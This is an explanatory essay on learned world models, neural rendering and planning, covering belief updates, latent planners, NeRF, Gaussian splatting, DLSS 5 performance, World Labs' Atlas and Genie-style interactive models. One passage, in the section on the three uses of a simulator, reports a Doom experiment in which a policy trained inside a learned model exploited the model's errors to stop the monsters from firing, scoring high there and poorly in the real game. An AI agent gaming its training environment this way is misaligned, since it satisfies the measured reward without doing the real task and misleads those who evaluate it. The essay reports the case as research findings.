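# Scaling learned graphics and world simulators, and what it means for planning in AI systems

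## What a learned simulator is and how a planner uses one

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next in an environment, usually given an action. For example, given a camera image of a table and a command to move a robot's gripper ten centimetres to the left, it might predict how the table will look, or where the things on it will be, a moment later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input, with a new command each time, produces a sequence of predictions called a rollout. A world model that runs step by step like this, so that a person or a program can act inside it, is a learned simulator. It learns its regularities from recorded data, unlike physics engines and game engines, which engineers write by hand.

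Some researchers build these models to produce images. In neural rendering, a network replaces some or all of the hand-written graphics code that draws a scene. Other researchers use the models to choose actions. A robot that can predict the results of a thousand possible movements can pick a good one before it moves. Both uses seem to require knowledge of how the world behaves, but whether better images lead to better decisions depends on what information a planner uses from a simulator.

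In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Making the World Differentiable* (1990) used a recurrent neural network as such a model. The current use of the term "world model" goes back to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained a network on recordings of a video game and then trained a player inside the network's version of the game.

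### The loop between agent and world

An agent, such as a person, a robot or a program, takes an action that changes the state of the world, meaning every object and its position, velocity and other properties. The agent observes part of that state, for example as the pixels of a camera frame, and chooses its next action in response. Textbooks on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) have used this loop for decades, and *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) starts from it. The essay is by World Labs, a company that builds 3D world models.

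The agent never receives the state itself. A camera shows the front of a mug and hides the handle. A single frame shows where a ball is and leaves out how fast it is moving, and no image shows how much a closed box weighs. The formal name for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, write it with a hidden state s, an observation o, an action a and a reward r at each time step t:

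- a transition function, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which gives the chance of each new state after an action;
- an observation function, p(o_t | s_t), which gives what the agent sees in that state;
- a reward function, p(r_t | s_t);
- a policy, the rule or network that picks a_t from everything the agent has seen and done so far.

Since many states fit the same observation, a careful agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, give the standard rule for updating it. Writing b for the belief,

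b_t(s_t) ∝ p(o_t | s_t) · Σ p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) · b_{t−1}(s_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over all earlier states. In words: push the old belief through the transition function to get a forecast, then weight each state by how well it explains the new observation. If a mug slides behind a cereal box, the forecast keeps the mug behind the box, and an image without a mug does nothing to contradict that. A network that merely continues the last frame plausibly has no such reason to bring the mug back. The problem turns up even in toy tasks. In one of the six that Hafner and colleagues used, a cart can roll out of the camera's view, and the model has to carry its position in memory until it returns.

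### Renderers, simulators and planners

People in different fields use "world model" for quite different products. A World Labs essay sorts them by what they output. A renderer outputs images for human eyes and is judged by how closely they resemble real ones. Video generators and interactive systems such as Google's Genie series are renderers. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry, physics and dynamics that a program can compute with. A planner outputs actions. The essay illustrates the difference with a generated drone shot over a city, where the buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.

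"Simulator" has a narrower and a wider meaning, and the two are often confused. World Labs uses the word only for systems that output state. In the wider, more common sense, a learned simulator is any world model that an agent can step through, even if it returns only images. Very few systems meet the narrower definition. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 papers with what physics engines and game engines provide. Of the 163 papers that presented an implementation, only 6 described a system that let a program look up physical parameters or the state of individual objects while the model was running.

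"Planner" has the opposite problem, because World Labs uses it broadly enough to include policies, which are networks that map a camera image and an instruction straight to a motor command without a prediction step. In the narrower sense, planning means choosing actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the most useful boundary, in which a world model predicts the next state and an agent selects the action. On this reading, a planner is a search procedure that calls a world model many times.

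The Shanghai team objects that World Labs classifies models by their outputs without specifying what they are internally. One internal representation could yield images, states or actions depending on the query, and the team cites Nvidia's Cosmos 3, which produces all three from a shared network. The objection seems right, and World Labs itself expects the categories to merge. World Labs also ranks simulation as the most consequential of the three, but its own product is in that category, so the ranking deserves more caution than the classification. The categories are still useful for evaluating evidence because each kind of output needs its own test. A good image score is little evidence that a model gets states right, and neither image nor state scores show whether a robot will pick up a cup.

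### Pixels, 3D scenes and latent features

A second choice is what the network predicts internally. Pixels are the obvious target because the internet has an enormous amount of video and anyone can spot mistakes by looking at the output. But predicting pixels takes a lot of compute, and convincing frames can hide wrong physics. Mistakes also grow over a long rollout because each prediction builds on earlier ones. This is called compounding error, and theorists can bound it under stated assumptions. Its visible result is drift, where objects and places change when they should not.

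An explicit 3D scene is easier to check. *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a model for controlling different robot hands and grippers, represents the robot and its surroundings as particles in space and predicts where the particles will go. A planner can then score outcomes geometrically, with errors measured in centimetres, and the predicted particles can be converted back into gripper positions using known geometry. But suitable data is scarce, and World Labs estimates that there is orders of magnitude less 3D material with geometry, material properties and physical annotations than internet video. Generated geometry can also look correct but have the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through each other, and either flaw is enough to make a physics engine produce nonsense.

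The remaining option is latent prediction, in which an encoder network turns each observation into a list of numbers (latent features) and the world model predicts the next list instead of the next image. Hafner and colleagues used images of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. Their latent state had 230 numbers, of which 200 served as memory and 30 carried the random part of the prediction. Their planner never generated an image. Later systems keep this arrangement at far larger scale. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent model from Meta with up to 8 billion parameters, whose decoder turns features back into video only so that people can look at them.

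A latent representation can be larger than the image it encodes. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran et al., 2025), an earlier Meta system, represents a frame of 256 by 256 pixels as a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers each. That is about 360,000 numbers, while the image itself has fewer than 200,000. The system saves computation in its predictor, which has about 300 million parameters. Cosmos, the video generator it was compared with, has 7 billion and builds up its output by removing noise in repeated passes. On the same graphics card, Cosmos took 4 minutes to evaluate 800 one-step predictions, or roughly 0.3 seconds each, while the latent model took 16 seconds for 8,000, or 2 milliseconds each.

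A latent model can lose information that the planner needs. If the encoder drops a thin cable on the floor, the planner can't steer a robot around it, however long it searches, and nobody can spot the omission by looking at the features. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds that latent models can overfit to the tasks and robot bodies in their training data. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Yann LeCun has argued that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant details of light and texture. The Shanghai team agrees that exact pixels are the wrong final goal, but values reconstruction as a way to find out what the compressed representation has lost.

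### Planning by search

Given a world model and a goal, a planner has to find a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is good. It cannot try every sequence, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. The usual answer in this field is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997 for a different purpose. It works like this:

1. Fix a horizon, the number of actions in a plan, and start with a broad bell curve for each action.
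2. Sample many candidate plans from those curves.
3. Roll each plan out in the world model.
4. Score each predicted outcome, either by its distance from a goal or by the reward the model predicts along the way.
5. Keep the best few plans and refit the curves to them, with a new centre and a new spread.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times.
7. Carry out only the first action of the resulting plan, look at the new observation, and start again from step 1.

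Step 7 is replanning, which engineers call receding-horizon or model-predictive control. It makes the system closed-loop, because the agent acts, observes the result and chooses again instead of carrying out a fixed sequence, as an open-loop system would.

In RoboJEPA, the goal is a single photograph of the finished task. The encoder turns it into goal features z_g. The planner then looks for the H actions that minimise ‖ẑ_{t+H} − z_g‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the features at the end of the rollout, ẑ_{t+H}, and the goal features.

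A small example shows the mechanics. Suppose a robot hand slides along a rail and should reach a point 20 cm to its right. One action moves it at most 13 cm, which is the limit Assran and colleagues set in their robot trials. Plans are two actions long, and the world model predicts that the hand moves exactly as commanded. The planner starts with curves centred on zero and draws six plans:

| Plan | First move (cm) | Second move (cm) | Predicted position (cm) | Distance from goal (cm) |
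|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | +4 | 13 | 7 |
| B | −5 | +8 | 3 | 17 |
| C | +12 | +5 | 17 | 3 |
| D | +2 | −7 | −5 | 25 |
| E | +6 | +12 | 18 | 2 |
| F | −3 | −6 | −9 | 29 |

The best three are A, C and E. Their first moves average 9 cm and their second moves 7 cm, so the planner samples the next round of plans around those values, with spreads of about 2.4 and 3.6 cm. Suppose the best three plans in that round are (11, 9), (10, 11) and (9, 10). Their average is two moves of 10 cm each. The model predicts that this plan will reach the goal, and the hand makes the first 10 cm move.

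Now suppose the real rail is stiff and the hand covers only 80% of any commanded distance. Its first move is 8 cm. Under a fixed plan, it would move another 8 cm and stop 4 cm short. With replanning, the camera shows that 12 cm remain, and the planner makes a new plan from there. If each new plan splits the remaining distance evenly between two moves, the hand is 12, 7.2, 4.3 and then 2.6 cm from the goal after successive moves, and it keeps getting closer even though the model's error is never corrected.

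Something close to this happened with a real robot arm. In one reaching task, Assran and colleagues used their model to score different single moves. The best-scoring move pointed in the right direction but was about half as long as the correct one. The arm still came within 4 cm of its goal in all three reaching tasks they show, and the error shrank at every step.

Replanning helps much less with other errors. If the model's prediction does not depend on the command, every plan gets the same score and the search has no basis for choosing among them, however good the predicted images are. If the model gets the direction of motion wrong, replanning keeps moving the hand away from its goal. A new observation also doesn't help after the hand has knocked a glass off the table. So replanning compensates for errors that leave the ranking of plans roughly intact and whose consequences the agent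 can still reverse. It works less well for long plans because errors compound, making the later steps of each rollout less reliable.

The search takes a lot of computation. Hafner and colleagues planned 12 steps ahead, with 10 rounds of drawing 1,000 candidate plans and refitting to the best 100, which comes to 120,000 predicted steps for every decision. A version without refitting, which drew 1,000 plans once and took the best, did worse on all their tasks. RoboJEPA's largest model needs several seconds for a multi-step plan, even with the work spread over several processors.

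A planner can also fail when the model is good enough. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) distinguish search error, a failure that another planner would avoid with the same model, scoring rule and budget, from model error, which no such planner could avoid. They studied three published latent models on two navigation tasks and on Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into place. On Push-T, the standard planner setting for one of these models is to test 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds and keep the best 30 each time, which takes 9,000 rollouts per plan. Two of the models read actions in blocks of five, but the released planner sampled every action separately, so the five moves in a block tended to cancel out. When Yin and colleagues sampled one decision per block and changed nothing else, failures fell from 135 to 61 in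 1,188 episodes. Search error therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures (38% at the low end of the confidence range).

Hafner and colleagues found similar evidence in an older comparison, where they also ran their planner with the true simulator in place of the learned one. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, the planner scored 656 with the true simulator and 662 with the learned model, so a perfect simulator didn't improve the score. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, it scored 825 with the true simulator and 700 with the learned model, so the model's errors lowered the score. A planning success rate always measures the model and the planner together, so a change in that rate is evidence about the model only if the planner stayed the same and was good enough to use the model.

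### Three uses, and what each one needs

An agent can use a learned simulator to plan at decision time. It consults the model before each action, so speed matters, as does ranking the currently available actions accurately. After each action, the agent observes the actual result and can correct for the model's errors.

A learned simulator can also be used to train a policy. The policy trains inside the model, perhaps for millions of steps, and then acts in the real world without search. It gets no real-world feedback during training, so it tends to exploit the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this in a task from the game Doom, where the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for every time step survived. In early runs, the player found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. With the model's randomness set near zero, the monsters never fired, whatever the player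 did. The resulting policy averaged 2,086 points inside the model but 193 in the real game, where random play earned 210. With much more randomness, the model was harder to exploit, and the policy scored 918 inside it and 1,092 in the real game.

The third use is testing. A finished policy, for a car or a warehouse robot, runs inside the simulator, and its score replaces trials that would be slow, costly or dangerous. The model has to reproduce the policy's failures about as often as they would really happen, but it doesn't need to suggest good actions. If it produces too few failures, it will pass a policy that crashes. Testers also want to repeat a run exactly and to know where every object was when the policy failed. Hand-written simulators commonly allow both. Wang, Deng and colleagues found little evidence in the literature on how far learned simulators can repeat a run. Learned simulators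 also seldom expose their objects (6 papers in 163).

How much an error matters therefore depends on how the model is used. If a model overstates every movement by a fifth, it may still work for a robot that replans, because the robot will correct the error using its camera. But a policy trained in that model could learn to stop short, and a test run in it could wrongly show that a parking manoeuvre is safe. Similarly, a wrong shadow may not matter to a latent planner, but it could disrupt a policy under test if that policy takes the generated images as input.

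Action fidelity, as distinct from visual fidelity, is how closely the predicted effects of an action match its real effects. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two and also requires evidence that the model is useful. A model is plausible if it preserves the relevant structure of a scene over time, and controllable if two different actions lead to different predictions that match what really happens. It is actionable only if an agent does measurably better with it than without it, under the same controller and computing budget. Most of the striking demonstrations of recent years concern how the output looks. The open questions are how much of each kind of fidelity a planner, a policy in training and a policy under test need, and whether methods that improve the pictures also improve action fidelity and usefulness.

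## Released graphics systems: what neural networks can draw in real time

Companies have been quicker to sell visual fidelity than other kinds of fidelity. By late 2026, people could buy a basketball game in which a neural network reworks the light on every player's skin, or generate a building from a few photographs and walk through it. How much these products show about learned simulators depends on which parts of the work the network does instead of ordinary code.

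### Why realistic images are expensive

A conventional graphics engine stores each object's shape as a mesh of triangles, each surface's look as a material (its colour, its roughness, how metallic it is), and the position and brightness of each light. In rasterisation, the fast method most games rely on, the graphics card projects every triangle onto the screen, keeps the nearest one at each pixel, and works out a colour from the material and the lights. The result tends to look flat because it leaves out light that bounces between surfaces. In a real room, a red carpet tints the white wall beside it, and a lamp brightens corners it doesn't shine on directly.

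James Kajiya put the full problem into one formula in *The Rendering Equation* (1986):

L_o(x, ω_o) = L_e(x, ω_o) + ∫ f(x, ω_i, ω_o) · L_i(x, ω_i) · cos θ_i dω_i

Here L_o is the light leaving point x in direction ω_o, and L_e is any light the surface emits. The integral adds up the light L_i arriving from every direction ω_i, weighted by the material function f and by the angle θ_i at which the light arrives. Light arriving at one surface has just left another, so finding L_i requires solving the same equation there. Path tracing estimates the answer by following random light paths through the scene and averaging the results. The random error, which viewers see as grain, shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times as many paths.

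A game running at 60 frames per second (fps) has 16.7 milliseconds to do all of this. A photorealistic film frame can take hours or days, according to Nvidia, and one hour is 216,000 times as long as the game has. Tracing more light paths wouldn't be enough to match film quality, because game studios also simplify the scene. They replace individual strands of hair with simpler shapes and model skin without its layers.

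### Fitting a scene to photographs

One way to avoid solving the equation is to learn its result. Photographs of a room from a hundred angles already contain the effects of every bounce of light. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues used this idea in *NeRF* (neural radiance field, 2020). They store a scene as a small network with about 5 megabytes of weights, without triangles or lamps. The network takes a position in space and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour c and a density σ, which measures how strongly that point blocks light.

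To compute a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at points along the ray, and blends the answers:

C = Σ T_i · (1 − e^(−σ_i δ_i)) · c_i, where T_i = e^(−Σ_{j<i} σ_j δ_j)

The distance between neighbouring points is δ_i. The bracket gives the share of light that one short stretch of the ray blocks, and T_i is the share that gets past everything in front of it. Because the calculation is differentiable, gradient descent can fit the network. The program picks random pixels from the photographs, renders them, measures the squared difference from the true colours, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It also needs each camera's position, which standard software can calculate by matching points between photographs. Fitting one scene took a day or two on a single graphics card. Drawing one image required 150 to 200 million network queries and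 took about 30 seconds.

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas et al., 2023) represents a scene with one to five million ellipsoids instead of a neural network. The ellipsoids are called Gaussians because their opacity fades from the centre along a bell curve. Each one is stored as 59 numbers: 3 for position, 3 for size, 4 for rotation, 1 for opacity, and 48 for a colour that varies with the viewing direction. At four bytes per number, three million Gaussians take up about 700 megabytes.

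The graphics card projects the ellipsoids onto the screen as flat blobs ("splats"), sorts them by depth and blends them from front to back. Suppose a pixel is covered by a red blob with opacity 0.6, then a blue one with opacity 0.5, then an opaque white wall. Red supplies 60% of the pixel's colour and lets 40% through. Blue supplies half of that remainder, or 20%, and the wall supplies the last 20%. NeRF blends colours by the same formula, but splatting skips empty space and never queries a network, so it can draw full-HD images at 30 fps or more.

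The fit starts from the rough point cloud that the camera-locating software produces. At each step, the program renders the scene from the viewpoint of one photograph, compares the result with that photograph, and uses gradient descent to move, stretch and recolour the Gaussians. Periodically, it also copies or splits Gaussians where detail is missing and deletes the nearly transparent ones. Kerbl and colleagues ran 30,000 steps per scene, which took less than an hour.

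Both methods can reach photographic quality, but in their basic form each fit covers one scene at one moment under one set of lights. Deleting a lamp from the room leaves its glow on the wall, because the fit records the colour of the lit wall rather than separating the light from the paint. Later versions can replay recorded motion, which is different from predicting the effect of a new action.

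### DLSS 5: redrawing an engine's frames

The alternative is to keep the engine and use a network to improve its output. Nvidia has sold networks for this since 2018 under the name DLSS (Deep Learning Super Sampling). Super Resolution enlarges a small frame, and Frame Generation inserts extra frames between those the engine draws. With both at aggressive settings, the engine draws a quarter of the pixels in one of every six frames, or 1 in 24 pixels overall, and the networks generate the rest.

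DLSS 5, which Nvidia released on 3 September 2026 in the game NBA 2K27, goes further by changing what the frame looks like. The engine passes the network the finished frame's colours and motion vectors, which record how far the contents of each pixel have moved since the previous frame. The network returns one altered frame with added effects that games usually leave out, such as light scattering under skin, light passing through ears, hair and leaves, and darker shadows where objects touch. Peddie, in *DLSS 5 moves AI into rendering*, lists other possible inputs, including depth, surface direction and roughness, but Nvidia's account suggests that the network mostly infers such properties from the frame. Nvidia also acknowledges that a better source frame, such as a path-traced one, gives a more accurate result.

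DLSS 5 uses a diffusion transformer that works directly on pixels, according to Peddie. Diffusion models normally start from random noise, so the same request produces a different picture each time. In a game, a player's face has to stay the same, so Nvidia designed DLSS 5 to give the same output for the same input. Nvidia also designed it to process one frame at a time, because a game cannot wait for a batch of future frames as a video generator can.

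DLSS 5 also avoids the main weakness of learned simulators, positional errors that compound over time, because it starts each frame from a new image of the engine's state. The network can still cause flicker or get the shine on a forehead wrong, but its mistakes don't affect the positions the engine uses to draw the next frame.

*NVIDIA DLSS 5 Neural Rendering Tested* (Killian, 2026) reports that developers control the strength of the effect by choosing among three versions of the model and adjusting fine detail and overall tone separately. They can also use masks to limit the changes to chosen parts of the image. Visual Concepts used a mask to fine-tune the characters in NBA 2K27 and preserve the likenesses of real athletes.

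Reviewers have judged the results mostly by eye. Engadget's *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 adds subtle details to NBA 2K27* describes the improvement as subtle, but compares the players to plastic mannequins when DLSS 5 is off. Andermahr, in *Nvidia DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 analyisert*, found that faces improved the most, but the difference was small during play. He found no graphical errors. Others dislike the changes. After Nvidia's first demonstration in March, Thacker (2026) noted that the before-and-after images showed more contrast with DLSS 5 on, particularly on faces.

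None of this shows that the added light is correct. A stricter test would compare DLSS 5's output with a slowly rendered, path-traced image of the same scene that includes all the detail the game leaves out. Errors seem likely because a lamp just outside the picture may leave few clues in the frame. Peddie similarly notes that the network cannot reproduce reflections accurately if the frame lacks the necessary information.

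### What the network costs per frame

Nvidia advertised 370 frames per second (fps) for its RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, at 4K resolution (3840 by 2160 pixels). TechSpot's *This Is How DLSS 5 Actually Performs (According to Nvidia)* points to the footnotes, which specify five generated frames for every rendered one. The engine was therefore rendering about 62 fps. Nvidia advertised 233 fps for the next card down, the RTX 5080, which implies about 39 rendered fps. Generated frames make motion look smoother but don't make the game respond faster to the player.

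TechSpot's *Testing DLSS 5's Real Performance (No 6X Frame Gen)* tested DLSS 5 with frame generation off. On the RTX 5090 at 4K, DLSS 5 cut the frame rate from 192 to 76 fps, a loss of 60%. Digital Foundry measured a fall from 128.4 to 62.7 fps, or 51%, according to Notebookcheck's *First DLSS 5 game tested*. The two results are close when converted to time per frame, with DLSS 5 adding 7.9 milliseconds in TechSpot's test and about 8.3 in Digital Foundry's.

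DLSS 5's slowdown should be compared in milliseconds per frame, because the percentage drop in frame rate depends on how fast the game ran beforehand. This helps explain why reported drops on the RTX 5080 range from 58% at Digital Foundry to as much as 73% in PC Gamer's *DLSS 5 can look good* (2026). Engadget reported 150 fps with DLSS 5 on an RTX 5090 at 4K, but that test probably included generated frames, because a pass that takes 7.9 milliseconds can run at most 127 times per second.

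The table gives TechSpot's estimates for the September model. The last column is the frame rate each card would reach at 4K if the rest of the game took no time.

| Graphics card | Added time at 2560 × 1440 (ms) | Added time at 4K (ms) | Upper limit at 4K (fps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 127 |
| RTX 5080 | 6.1 | 13.7 | 73 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 7.8 | 17.0 | 59 |
| RTX 5070 | 10.2 | 22.1 | 45 |
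| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 14.1 | 31.1 | 32 |
| RTX 5060 | 16.9 | 37.8 | 26 |
| RTX 5050 | 24.0 | 53.1 | 19 |

Players can do little to reduce these times. The network runs after Super Resolution has enlarged the frame, so it always processes every output pixel. 4K has 2.25 times as many pixels as 2560 by 1440, and the pass took 2.2 times as long on average. When TechSpot lowered the game's graphics settings from maximum to low, the RTX 5090 gained only 9 fps.

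A smaller network helps. On 13 October 2026, Nvidia announced a model that it described as twice as fast as its predecessor, in *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia doubles DLSS 5 performance, reduces 4K VRAM usage by 20%* reports that it has about 118 million parameters, 24% fewer than before, and raises frame rates by up to 1.4 times. TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?* found it nearly twice as fast but still demanding to run.

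The two Nvidia figures are consistent. Halving the 7.9 milliseconds would shorten TechSpot's 4K frame from 13.2 to 9.2 milliseconds and raise the RTX 5090's frame rate from 76 to 109 fps, 1.4 times as high. Larger gains are possible where the network took up nearly all of the frame time. Tom's Hardware's *Official DLSS 5 running on unsupported games* reports an improvement of up to 90% in one modder's Witcher 3 comparison.

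The October model is less than half the size of V-JEPA 2's predictor and about a sixtieth the size of Cosmos, probably because it does not have to predict where anything will move.

### Is it rendering or a filter?

Critics often call DLSS 5 a filter, and some testers describe it similarly. Killian calls it "generative post-processing". Peddie argues that DLSS has become part of the renderer, because the network interprets a 3D scene and determines how its light and materials should look. Nvidia calls it the final rendering stage.

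"Filter" better describes how DLSS 5 works. The network runs on a frame after the game has done all its usual drawing, and it doesn't change the underlying geometry. Modders have added it to many games whose developers did nothing to support it, which suggests that it needs little special information from the engine. Peddie is right that the network does more than an ordinary colour filter, which could not make an ear glow when a light is behind it. But neural rendering in the full sense replaces graphics code, and DLSS 5 so far mainly adds effects that the code left out.

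### Atlas and Marble: generating the place itself

People also had to build NBA 2K27's arena and scan its players. World Labs wants to generate such scenes from a few pictures. Its *Atlas* (2026) is a model trained on text, images, video and 3D data. A user supplies one or more images, each with a position in space, and a camera path. Atlas generates what the camera would see along that path, for up to a minute at 1440p.

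Atlas addresses a problem similar to the one radiance fields solve, but with far fewer photographs. NeRF learns a single scene, so it can't use other scenes to fill gaps between the photographs. Atlas can fill them with what it learned from other scenes. In one demonstration, World Labs gave Atlas a single ground-level photograph and asked for an aerial view. Atlas reproduced the garden in the photograph and invented the rest. A second photograph let it place the real cottage next to the garden, and a third let it add the real main house.

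World Labs says that two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, and that Atlas outperforms specialised reconstruction models. But the invented parts look as convincing as the faithful ones. Given two unrelated pictures, Atlas makes up doorways and hallways to join them. A film-maker may want that, but a robot using the reconstruction could plan a route through a doorway that doesn't exist.

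Atlas can also output explicit 3D, and World Labs plans to use it in future versions of Marble, its product for generating 3D worlds from text, images or video. Marble can export a world as Gaussian splats or as triangle meshes. The large model then runs only once, to create the scene, and an ordinary graphics card can draw the splats from any angle in real time. A stored scene also cannot drift, so a wall stays the same when a visitor turns away and looks back.

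### Letting a physics engine supply the motion

Splats alone give a physics engine nothing to push against. A ball dropped into a room made only of splats falls through the floor, because the file has no solid surfaces. A collision mesh provides them. It is an invisible, simplified shell of triangles that follows the visible surfaces, and the physics engine uses it in a loop that runs many times per second:

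1. Apply gravity and any motor forces to each movable object, and advance the object by a small step.
2. Check whether it now overlaps the collision mesh or another object.
3. Where it does, calculate the contact and friction forces, and correct its position and velocity.
4. Pass the new positions to the renderer, which draws the splats and the movable objects.

The first three steps don't use a neural network. The laws of motion are in the code, so a ball can bounce properly in a room that wasn't in any training video. But the result depends on how accurate the mesh is. If the mesh lies two centimetres above the visible floor, the ball will bounce two centimetres above the floor.

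The mesh also leaves out much of the state. It gives shapes, but someone still has to supply masses and friction and decide which things can move. If a mug and a table form one continuous surface, a robot cannot lift the mug until someone separates them, and even then the mug's shadow may remain in the table's colours. Physics engines also struggle with some materials, such as cloth and food, however realistic the splats are. The combination is attractive for rigid objects in a mapped building. World Labs promotes Atlas for such "real-to-sim" work, in which developers turn a real place into a simulated one for robots.

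In this arrangement, as in DLSS 5, hand-written code determines what an action does. Improving how Nvidia's network renders skin would not change the path of a shot in NBA 2K27. The products are good evidence that a network can handle appearance within milliseconds on one graphics card when an engine supplies the state, but very weak evidence that a network could replace the engine. The engine's job is harder in at least one respect, because errors about motion compound. Systems that generate the next frame from a player's command, without an engine, are a more direct test of whether a network can do that job.

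## Released interactive world models: how they work and how long they stay consistent

GameNGen runs the 1993 shooting game Doom without any of Doom's code. When a player presses a key, a neural network draws the next frame, including monsters, opening doors and an ammunition counter that goes down. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues at Google described the system in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024). With its Genie series, Google DeepMind has since extended the idea from one game to almost any scene a user can describe. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, one of Genie's developers explains that no game engine runs in the background. If a user bumps into a ball, the network alone determines that the ball rolls.

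Interactive world models simulate the world themselves, which DLSS 5 leaves to the game engine. Their errors compound, so how long a generated world stays consistent matters at least as much as how good it looks.

### From video generator to simulator

An ordinary video generator turns a prompt into a finished clip. To make the generator playable, engineers have to add controls and change how it handles time.

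The generator works on compressed video. In the first Cosmos models, which Nvidia described in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), an encoder merges blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and groups of eight frames. A clip of 121 frames at 1280 by 704 pixels shrinks from 327 million numbers to 3.6 million, which the network handles as 56,320 tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture over a few frames. This saves a lot of computation, but merging frames delays the response to controls. A model that produces eight frames at a time, at 24 fps, can respond to a new command only every third of a second. GameNGen compresses each frame separately, so every frame can reflect the latest key press.

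The network that predicts the next frame is usually a diffusion model. Write x for the compressed next frame, ε for random noise of the same size, and τ for a noise level between 0 and 1. During training, the program mixes the two,

x_τ = (1 − τ) · x + τ · ε,

and adjusts the network v to minimise

‖v(x_τ, τ, past, a) − (ε − x)‖²,

where "past" stands for the earlier frames and a for the player's action. In words: given a noisy frame, estimate the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. Suppose one number in the true frame is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At τ = 0.5 the mixture is 0.2, and the right answer is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Moving half that distance in the opposite direction gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original number. (This version is called flow matching, and GameNGen uses a close relative.)

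To generate a frame, the program starts from pure noise and takes a series of such steps. One step is rarely enough, because many frames are possible at first and the network's estimate is roughly their average, which looks blurred.

For the controls, GameNGen's developers took Stable Diffusion, an image generator that follows text, and replaced the text with key presses. They trained it on 900 million frames, recorded while a separate program learned to play Doom. In Genie 2, DeepMind made the controls stronger with a technique called classifier-free guidance. The program computes its estimate with and without the action, then exaggerates the difference:

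v = v_without + w · (v_with − v_without)

When w is above 1, a key press changes the picture more. This makes the world feel more responsive, but the formula doesn't keep the size of the movement realistic.

An ordinary video generator denoises all the frames of a clip together, so each frame can depend on later ones. This can't work in a game, where the player hasn't chosen the later actions yet. Developers therefore mask the network so that each frame depends only on itself and earlier frames. The model then generates frames one after another, or autoregressively. *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (TechTalks, 2025) compares this to a language model writing one word at a time.

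### Reaching real time

To run at 24 fps, a model has to generate each frame in 42 milliseconds. GameNGen, running on one of Google's AI chips, takes 10 milliseconds for each denoising step and another 10 to turn the result into pixels. It uses four steps, so each frame takes 50 milliseconds, which gives 20 fps. A typical video generator uses about 50 steps, which would give about 2 fps at the same speed per step.

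Distillation reduces the number of steps by training a fast student model to match a slow teacher. *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a student that generates a piece of video in four steps. The training program adds noise to this video and passes it to two networks, which estimate the video without the noise. One network has learned from real video, and the other keeps learning from the student's output. The difference between their estimates indicates how the student's video differs from real video, and the program adjusts the student to reduce that difference. Because the student doesn't have to reproduce any particular clip, the teacher can use future frames even though the student can't. The teacher needed 219 seconds to generate a 128-frame clip, while the student began showing video after 1.3 seconds and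 continued at 9.4 fps.

Making a world model faster usually lowers its quality somewhat. *Game Worlds on Tap*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, describes Genie 2 as responding to keyboard input in real time, but only a distilled version did so, and DeepMind made its published examples with the slower original. Such distillation also tends to favour typical outputs over rare ones. A player may not notice that rare outcomes are missing, but someone testing a robot would miss a gripper slip that happens one time in fifty.

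The remaining saving comes from reusing stored results. Most of these systems use a transformer, a type of network that processes each token using information from the tokens before it. The information from past frames doesn't change, so the program computes it once and keeps it in a cache.

A long memory takes a lot of computation. At Cosmos's ratio of 3,520 tokens for every eight frames, one minute of video at 24 fps takes about 634,000 tokens. Comparing the tokens of each new eight-frame group with all of those takes 2.2 billion comparisons in every layer at every denoising step. To reduce this computation, developers shorten the memory or thin it out, and either choice affects how long a world stays consistent.

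### Learning controls from unlabelled video

GameNGen's training data included the key the player pressed in every frame, but internet video lacks this information. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained *Genie*, the first model of the series, without it, using 30,000 hours of footage from two-dimensional platform games.

An encoder takes the past frames and the next frame and summarizes the change between them as one of eight codes, called latent actions. A decoder then reconstructs the next frame using only the past frames and the code. Gradient descent trains the two together. A frame of 160 by 90 pixels contains 43,200 numbers and a choice among eight codes carries only three bits, so the code cannot contain the picture itself. The code helps the decoder most when it carries information that can't be predicted from the past frames, which in a platform game is mainly what the player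 did.

After training, the program discards the encoder and the user picks the code. The codes have no names, but each kept a fairly stable meaning across games, such as moving left or jumping.

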